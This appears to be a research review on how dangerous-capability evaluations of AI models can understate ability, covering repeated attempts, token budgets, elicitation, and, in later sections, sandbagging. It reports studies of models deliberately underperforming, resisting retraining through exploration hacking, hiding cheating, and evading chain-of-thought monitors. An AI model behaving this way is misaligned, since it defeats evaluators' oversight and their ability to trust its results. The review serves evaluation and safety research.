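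*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) adds that attempts can be independent even when they use the same model or prompt. Repeated runs at one task can still share a low success rate because of a poor prompt, and more runs would then measure that rate more precisely without showing what a better prompt could do. The paper recommends recording results by task and by attempt, to separate luck from difficulty. It also lists several reasons why success might stop rising with more attempts, including a budget that is too small and a faulty checker, so a plateau is weak evidence that the remaining tasks are impossible.

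Looking at where runs stop can help explain a failure. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failures revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. That version also completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, but with so few runs the increase could be due to chance.

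### Knowing which attempt worked

An attacker who gets 300 answers from a model, one of them correct, gains nothing from the repetition if they can't tell which one is correct. Choosing at random gives them a 1 in 300 chance of picking it. Pass@k doesn't account for this problem because the evaluators' marking program identifies the correct answer.

In tests by Spence and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every task at least once in four attempts, but on 69 of the 262 programs some attempts succeeded and others failed. Spence and colleagues note that a user without the private marking program would have to choose among the attempts, and their study didn't test any method of choosing. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 produced 8 correct reports and 28 false alarms. For the larger body of code, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. In a reply to a reader, Heelan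 argued that even 99% nonsense doesn't matter if something can filter it out.

Standard tools can already detect some kinds of software flaw automatically. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because these tools catch them when the program runs. They had earlier used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which proved to be real. With checks this good, even a very low success rate can be useful to an attacker.

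In biology, a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one to a person without training, and checking it may take laboratory work. An expert could discard many bad answers by reading them. Repeated attempts therefore help an expert more than a novice, and a threat model limited to novices would omit this.

### The price of a failed attempt

Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched the OpenBSD operating system for flaws. One run found a serious flaw that had been there for 27 years. That run cost less than $50, but as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs averaged under $20 each, so the attacker with $1,000 in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template could afford about 50. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed is about 40%.

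The same report shows how a low success rate can look like inability. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, which Anthropic had described as a success rate near zero. A test of ten runs would probably have recorded no successes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 was clearly much less capable, but its two successes show that it could sometimes do the task.

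Searching a copy of a program for flaws is cheap and private. Attacking a live network is riskier, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed and ending the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%,

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. If defenders notice 20% of failures, it falls to about 5%. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* were still noisy, and AISI's exercises carried no penalty for setting off alerts, so neither set of results shows how long a real campaign would last.

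An attacker may avoid much of this risk by practising on a copy of the target. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises pass@k as a measure of everyday computer assistants because, on an unchanging test, it rewards finding one successful sequence of actions and replaying it. This is a good objection when a person wants an assistant to work the first time, but finding a sequence to replay may be an attacker's whole aim if the target closely matches the copy.

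Biological work is slow by comparison. If an attempt took a month, 300 attempts by one team would take 25 years. In a year the team could make 12 attempts, and if each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 11%. Failed attempts also use up materials, and the team may not be able to tell whether the model's advice, the materials or someone's technique was at fault. A lack of practical skill may spoil every attempt.

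People disagree about how scarce such skill is. The LessWrong forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes basic laboratory skills that often take months to learn from experienced scientists, and terrorists can't easily arrange that training. A commenter who had learned one of these skills as a high-school intern called this "a very thin line of defense" and added that some people with radical beliefs have science degrees. Blind repetition does seem to be a poor strategy in biology because laboratory work is slow. But that slowness offers less protection against a patient group with some training, or against a model whose success rate is well above 1%.

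### Many attackers, and attackers who learn

A threat model usually describes one attacker, but a released model is available to every attacker. If thirty people each make ten attempts, they make 300 in total. They will also differ in skill, equipment and ideas, so an obstacle that stops one may not stop the others. A developer needs to estimate how many people would try, and how many times each, before it can say what success rate is low enough.

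Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this difference in scale. They note that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful output, even if no such output appears in the test. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one harmful output from *n* queries is

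1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

A few unusually effective queries can account for most of this total. Jones and colleagues therefore measured how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, and extended the trend. They tested the method on requests for harmful chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

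This method gives evaluators much more information about a set of failures than a count of zero successes does, but its forecasts assume that the test queries resemble those people will send after release and that attackers don't adapt. The method is also harder to apply to long agentic tasks, where evaluators can't easily calculate the probability of a whole successful run.

Real attackers adapt. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. Ten attempts then succeed at least once about 43% of the time, compared with 10% if the attacker learns nothing. The ceiling for repeated attempts therefore doesn't apply to someone who learns. The success rate of a single run also rises when people correct the model's mistakes as they go or give the run more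 time.

Evaluators can employ a red team that learns in the same way, but Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent repetition would need a different person, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. By the formula for zero successes, one failed campaign leaves an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns. The failure can still be good evidence if the evaluators know that the same procedure usually succeeds against a model that has the capability. Kaur found that developers often build models suitable for this check but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds against them.

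## Weak prompting, small budgets and missing fine-tuning

An accidental fault in the prompt, the software or the budget can make an able model fail every time, so doing more runs won't correct for poor elicitation. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging and needs different remedies.) *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that unless a claim about a model's capabilities states how the testers elicited them, it is only a claim about "a testing configuration".

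### How an able model comes to fail

In its guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls a failure "spurious" if a little training data, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task causes problems on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of budget. METR based these categories on experience and had not tested them experimentally.

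Refusals are the best-known spurious failure. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusals lowered the model's performance in red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests. It therefore took several scores from an earlier, helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were worse than the final model's. Evaluators who remove refusals can therefore end up testing a model that is weaker in other ways.

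A poor prompt can lead a model to misunderstand its situation. METR's examples include a model that waits for a confirmation nobody will send, one that does half the task and suggests that a person finish it, and one that denies having internet access when it has a browser.

Formatting and grading errors can make a model fail a task it is able to do. A marking program may reject a right answer because of its layout, or the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. Anthropic says the automatic scoring in one of its biology tests may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of the ten targets in that test, but this is weak evidence of inability if the scoring is unreliable.

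Evaluators usually give each run a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run that uses up its budget counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution.

Missing fine-tuning can also hide a model's abilities. After its initial training, a model can continue a text but may be poor at following instructions or using tools until developers train it further. An attacker who has the weights could also train the model on the harmful task itself, and a test without fine-tuning would not show how well it could do the task after that training.

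### Early measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure many kinds of improvement on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score once it has, say, a better prompt or a web browser. If a model without the improvement would need training compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. If the gain is 5, evaluators who leave out the improvement see roughly the score that a model trained with a fifth of the compute would reach with it.

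Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other researchers' published results, so they did not have much confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains were also limited to one kind of task. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but does little for its general ability.

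METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agentic and question-answering tasks. The model before post-training succeeded 5% of the time. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools, revised the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

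METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and the tasks were not chosen to represent dangerous capabilities. Developers had probably already optimised their models for ordinary tasks like these, so there may have been easier gains left on dangerous ones. METR also found that two open-source agent scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model, so an evaluator who uses a ready-made scaffold can easily lower the score by accident.

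In the study, METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens per task, and their success rates had stopped rising by the time they had used that many. That budget is now outdated, because more recent models can make use of a hundred times as many tokens.

### Token budgets in 2026

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols,

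*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*(*B*₀) + *b* log₂(*B*/*B*₀),

where *s*(*B*) is the success rate with budget *B*, *B*₀ is the starting budget and *b* is the gain per doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings. If each added five points, a model that scored 10% with the smaller budget would score about 32% with the larger one. The formula must eventually fail, since no score can pass 100%, but nothing in it tells evaluators where.

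These long runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so the attacker with $1,000 in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template could afford about a hundred. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical sophistication.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of token budget on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on AISI's cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the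 past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

AISI set the low cap because models otherwise succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. A low cap and a simple scaffold also make models easier to compare. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer who uses the resulting score in an inability argument is relying on a test that its designers know understates what the model can do.

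A fixed cap also distorts the results by cutting off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that most resemble a real operation. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. The 32-step company-network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

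Large budgets may help more in cybersecurity than in most fields, because an agent can run its code and see whether it worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks in other fields. They compared each model's score at the largest budget usually published for the benchmark with its score at a larger one.

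| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
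| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets still matter in software work, even though the gains there were small. Published tests already allow millions of tokens, and AISI reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet every model stopped improving within it. That may be because the models had no way to check their answers, or because the questions depend on knowledge that more thinking can't supply. Biological proxies made up of written questions could behave the same way, so their gap may not be as large as the one in cybersecurity.

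Newer models generally benefited more from large token budgets. On AISI's cyber exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Evaluators who keep the budget fixed for consistency may therefore underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than they did the previous model's.

### The RE-Bench scores

Two teams can test the same model and get very different results. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, while METR had previously obtained 0.51 on the same subset. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. The choice of evaluator therefore made ten times as much difference to the score as the change of model.

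Anthropic's 2025 system card for Sonnet 3.7 describes giving the model tools and example prompts, studying its failures and rewriting the prompts to prevent them. The company also said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Some of the difference in scores may come from how each team ran or scored the tasks, but the published information doesn't show how much.

The scores mattered because Anthropic used its AI research tests for "rule-out", reasoning that a model that failed a large share of them was unlikely to speed up AI research greatly. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman argues that failing to draw out the model's full abilities undermines Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 3.7 could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

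RE-Bench was only part of the evidence for that claim. Sonnet 3.7 also solved 23% of a set of hard software problems, well below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. But METR's RE-Bench score was about 2.4 times Anthropic's. If better elicitation had raised the software score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 56%. There is no evidence that it would have, but two competent teams' results can differ by more than a margin that looks comfortable.

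Stein-Perlman gives another example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. The company later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72.

### The RNA design task

A dispute over Mythos 5.1 concerned a proxy task that the model passed. Anthropic worked on the task with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic calls the task an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences.

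Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and it made eight attempts. Anthropic set two benchmarks for the model's average score: beating the 75th percentile of the human participants, and beating the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both prediction and design. One attempt at prediction beat the best human, but Anthropic does not report that the model's average did.

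Outside reviewers estimated that the people in the comparison had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and comparable researchers' time at about $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 for two to three hours of work. The comparison is rough because it treats money spent on a person and money spent on a model as equivalent effort. But the reviewers had good reason to ask for a larger model budget, since the model had not reached the top of the scale and large budgets often help on difficult tasks. They recommended that Anthropic increase the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit.

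Anthropic ran a version with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the model also received eight reports from another model's earlier attempts, along with their scores. The improvement could have come from the reports, the time or the tokens, so the result can't replace a curve of performance against budget.

The reviewers nevertheless agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on weaknesses that experts had found when working with the model, and did not depend on a low score in the RNA task. Under-elicitation is a bigger problem when a developer relies on a model's failure as evidence. Here the model scored well, so under-elicitation would mean that it should have scored even higher.

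### How evaluators reduce the gap

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final measurement. They run the model on the development set, examine its failures and fix the most important causes, then repeat. They may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing, but they must remove all spurious failures.

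When the model's failure on a test-set task is spurious, evaluators may repair the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures as they are, because correcting each one would amount to solving the tasks for the model. A third party can read the records to check whether the evaluators classified the failures fairly.

Failure analysis can also reveal unsuspected problems with the set-up. If a model often fails easy tasks, for instance, the elicitation is probably at fault. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are known, to see whether it produces the expected score.

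Developers often have several versions of a model from different stages of training. METR recommends using the version that performs best, or a few that there is good reason to expect will perform best. This protects against relying on a version that happens to be weak at the task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also recommends practices such as starting from a suitable baseline and recording techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't try them again.

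For budgets, the main remedy is to plot the score against the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is rising at the cap by

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points. The result is the gain to expect from a tenfold increase if the curve kept its slope. They treat anything below one point as a plateau. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, *g* is about 10 and the evaluators have stopped too early.

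Irregular has proposed another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise again when the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest, to measure capability without overspending. This is sensible, but that budget can be too small to reveal the hardest tasks a model can do. An attacker who needs only one success on a valuable target may be willing to pay more than the minimum.

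### Why a plateau is not a ceiling

If each new idea adds almost nothing after weeks of work, a team has nearly exhausted its own approach. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that their flat curves describe what happened under their procedure and don't rule out larger gains with a different scaffold or a different use of the tokens. On three of their benchmarks, at least 92% of the runs that never found a correct answer ended with plenty of tokens left because the model kept repeating itself. A larger budget would not have helped those runs, but a prompt that broke the repetition might have.

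Trying more new strategies also raises the chance of finding one that works. If each had an independent 1% chance of producing a large improvement, a team that tried 20 would probably find nothing, while outsiders who tried 500 would almost certainly find at least one, which everyone else could copy once it was published.

METR concedes that another team trying 100 strategies might achieve large gains within a week. It asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a similar limit for developers, who can have their own staff and models play the adversary but probably can't produce a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The problem is worst for models whose weights are public, because people can keep improving them for years.

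To check evaluators' judgement, METR proposes having a second team try to beat the first team's score, and later comparing the evaluators' forecasts with what the model turned out to do. If second teams repeatedly found only small gains, a plateau in scores would become better evidence of the model's limits. The RE-Bench scores suggest it would be unwise to assume in advance that the gains will be small.

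### Elicitation beyond an attacker's reach

Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands, for example by giving it information that no attacker would have. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in one version of the test, told them whether each answer was correct. The larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 8.3 points without it.

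Even the version without feedback was scored generously, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who couldn't check the answers would have been left with the worse one.

Bugs and memorised solutions can also inflate a score. But METR warns that a developer could use this concern to dismiss inconvenient successes. It recommends that evaluators look for specific evidence of memorisation and not exclude a result merely because it is surprisingly good.

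Cost and skill also limit what people can get out of a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that cost would take $500,000, and even at 0.01% it would take $5,000. The non-expert with $1,000 couldn't afford either, though a criminal group might. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. A novice may therefore get much less from a model than its best score suggests.

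*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, which ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model. AISI similarly considers whether an attacker could write good prompts, judge the answers and pay for the computing. This is fairer than assuming that every attacker has a laboratory's resources, but evaluators have to apply it carefully, because a large token budget takes money but hardly any skill, and a scaffold that a novice could not build may later be free to download.

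If a model fails the proxy task even with expert prompts, fine-tuning and a grader that reports every mistake, that is stronger evidence than a failure under ordinary conditions that weaker attackers would also fail. If it passes with this help, evaluators need to repeat the test with the help removed to find out which attackers could have got the same result.

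## Models that deliberately underperform

Evaluators can fix a bad prompt or a small budget, but this may achieve nothing if the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A model might do this if a high score would lead its developer to retrain it, restrict it or withhold it from release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that developers can also cause the same behaviour. A malicious developer could train a model to fail dangerous capability tests, and a careless one could train away a model's open refusals and leave it giving worse answers without saying so.

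Evaluators can usually see when a model refuses a task, and they can often avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because, when done well, it looks exactly like an honest failure, in which the model tries but lacks the skill.

Real transcripts don't always fit these categories. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it had another model screen 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability evaluations, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that looked most suspicious. In four of them, the model found a way to cheat but declined to use it, and sometimes got no credit for the task as a result. In five, it submitted a good answer and then refused to take part. Anthropic classed one transcript as possible sandbagging. In it, the model had found the correct answers by cheating, then submitted a less accurate result than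 it could have because a perfect one would look suspicious. If its written reasoning is accurate, it was hiding the cheating rather than its ability.

### Why fine-tuning looked like a safeguard

A model can ignore a prompt to do its best, but supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on correct solutions. If the model already has the skill, a little of this training should bring it out, and evaluators can then measure the skill on new tasks.

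Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to hide abilities. Each model was trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could therefore measure a model's full performance with the password, then check how much of it other methods recovered. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, in some cases even when they were protected by a different password.

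In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from a tougher kind built with a technique called circuit-breaking. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have badly underestimated that model's coding ability.

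In both earlier studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues made the problem more realistic by having one team build five models and another team work out which were deliberately underperforming. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three honest models as underperforming, including one that was a copy of a small model the team already had, padded to look bigger.

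The testers then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on one correct demonstration fully restored the sandbagging models' performance. But it also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by ten points on a set of science questions, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

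Taylor and colleagues also found that training the models not to refuse recovered none of the two sandbagging models' lost performance, so using a helpful-only model does not protect against sandbagging. When a model underperformed only on selected tasks, training it on other tasks did not reliably help either, so evaluators have to train the model on the task they are testing.

### Where fine-tuning can fall short

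Good demonstrations for fine-tuning may not exist. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models on a weak model's answers, the models scored higher than the weak model but below their own hidden level of ability. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people writing the demonstrations. Redwood Research also describes "more boring failures". For example, a model might do better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating human solutions, or it might need more examples than evaluators have.

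A more exotic possibility is gradient hacking, in which a model chooses its outputs so that training changes it only in ways it favours. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would struggle to do this against supervised fine-tuning, citing attempts to build models that resist retraining. In one method, developers with full control over the training optimise a model's weights directly for resistance, yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning consistently undo the result. A model that can influence only its own outputs and internal activity has fewer options than those developers. The argument is reasonable, but it could weaken as methods for building resistant models improve, and it covers only supervised fine-tuning.

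Evaluators without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often recovered hidden abilities too. However, the model must sometimes make a good attempt, or there is nothing to reinforce. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, therefore lists "no exploration hacking" as the key assumption of such tests. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately limits what it tries during training in order to influence the result.

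Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that people can train a model to underperform deliberately. They trained versions of an open 14-billion-parameter model to hold back on certain biology questions or on coding tasks related to AI research, then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning. The most strongly trained versions stayed near their low starting scores, even though they kept performing well on tasks they had no reason to fail. To an evaluator, such a run would look like an attempt to teach a model something it could not learn.

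Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the resistance. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% within ten training steps. On the coding tasks, about 100 steps of training on selected good solutions from a smaller model restored normal performance. Other models could also tell the resisting models from less able ones by reading their outputs. These results come from one family of models and one reinforcement learning method, and Jang and colleagues point out that larger models might resist in ways that are harder to detect. But a model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning can no longer count, on its own, as proof that it lacks the ability.

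### What behaviour alone can establish

*What Lies Beyond Perception*, published in October 2026, treats the problem mathematically, describing any system, whether a model or its evaluator, by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that the system cannot tell apart belong to the same group, and these groups form a partition of the inputs. The system's reply can depend only on the input's group.

Suppose a model *B* can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model *C* can. Then *B* has enough information to give exactly the reply that *C* would give to any input *s*:

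*β*_B(*s*) = *β*_C(*s*) for every *s*,

where *β* is the function from inputs to replies. If it does so, no test of its behaviour can distinguish the two models, however hard the questions or sharp the evaluator. The results are therefore no evidence of which one the evaluator is facing.

A strong model can pass for a weak one, but a weak model cannot pass for a strong one if the evaluator checks the right inputs. A model that reads every 8 as a 3, for example, has to reply to both in the same way, so it will get one of them wrong if the correct replies differ. Behaviour can therefore show that a model makes a distinction, but it can show that a model fails to make one only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. The paper concludes that a safety case for inability based on behaviour alone must assume this cooperation.

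The proof assumes that the model is fixed and carries nothing over from one input to the next. Random choices count as part of the input. To establish even the lower bound with certainty, the evaluator would have to try every relevant input, which nobody can do in practice.

The central result is close to a truism, since two systems that always behave alike will look alike. It shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, but not whether any real model does it or could. A real model would have to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes as well as its successes, and any slip might expose it. The theory also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input can distinguish every input without being able to do any other task.

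The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning or adding random noise to a model's weights, because both produce a different model. The paper cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which noise made honest models perform worse but often improved models that were underperforming on purpose, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. Jang and colleagues saw a similar temporary improvement in their resisting models. A developer who has only tested a fixed model with prompts can't use either result and is relying on the model's cooperation, whether or not the safety case states that assumption.

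### Whether current models recognise tests and hold back

A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies beat its predecessors, so later models may well do better.

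Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show how often a model would consider this unprompted, or act on it. They regard the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, but that assumes the models answered honestly. Li and colleagues did not test this assumption, and a model could deliberately underperform on this benchmark too.

Some models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model said this so often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says it much more often than earlier models, though this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

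There is less evidence that models act on this awareness to hide an ability, and most of it comes from scenarios designed to tempt them. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about a test's consequences could lower performance in models not trained to deceive. On coding tasks, though, models wrote that they intended to fail and then produced correct code.

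Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between reasoning and action in 12 leading models. They left files in the models' working environment that described a training process, with up to three levels of detail about why a low score might be in the model's interest. A judging model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking with the most detail and 17.9% with the least. In many other responses, the model discussed the situation but didn't underperform. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models have no natural tendency toward exploration hacking. That seems fair for ordinary conditions, but 17.9% is not small when the model only had to read about its training.

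There is stronger evidence that models can hide deliberate underperformance than that they are inclined to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. It was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Much of the reassuring evidence about current models comes from reading that reasoning. Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview would probably have caught a model that wrote down a plan to fail but could easily have missed one that didn't.

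### Misuse by people and models acting alone

Sandbagging matters less when the threat is a person misusing the model. If a model holds back from everyone, an attacker gets the same poor help as the evaluators did. To mislead evaluators about misuse, the model would have to recognise the test, hide its ability, and later offer that ability to an attacker. A model has no obvious reason to do this of its own accord. The main exceptions are a person who planted a password in the model and could unlock the ability later, and an attacker who obtained the weights and could fine-tune the model. Evaluators can guard against the fine-tuning case by fine-tuning the model on the proxy task themselves, if they have good enough demonstrations.

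When the threat is a model acting without human direction, the model being tested also decides when to use its abilities, so it could fail every proxy task and still do the harmful task later. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* treats sandbagging mainly as a problem of this kind, in which a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, does badly on purpose. An inability argument about such a model may be circular. Its purpose is to show that the model would be safe even if its goals were bad, but it depends on the model's failures being genuine, which is reasonable to assume only if its goals are good.

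A developer can try to avoid this circularity by showing that the model is not skilled enough to deceive its evaluators, but the model could also deliberately fail the tests behind that claim. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on Mythos Preview. It had moderate confidence that the model could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret. One reason it gave for not being more confident was that the model might have been sandbagging, since Anthropic had not fine-tuned it on the tasks.

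## Tools and access that attackers have and tests withhold

A model that tries its best can still fail a proxy task because it lacks a tool that an attacker would give it. The attacker equivalence step rules this out by assuming that a real attacker could get no more out of the model than the evaluators did. A test can also give the model something many attackers lack, such as the target's source code, even while denying it the internet access that nearly every attacker has.

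### Where a test and an attack can differ

The table lists seven affordances and the bias each can introduce when evaluators use the score to estimate what an attacker could do.

| Affordance | If only the attacker has it | If only the test supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Score too low: the model can't download tools or read documentation | Score too high, especially if the model finds the exercise's solution online |
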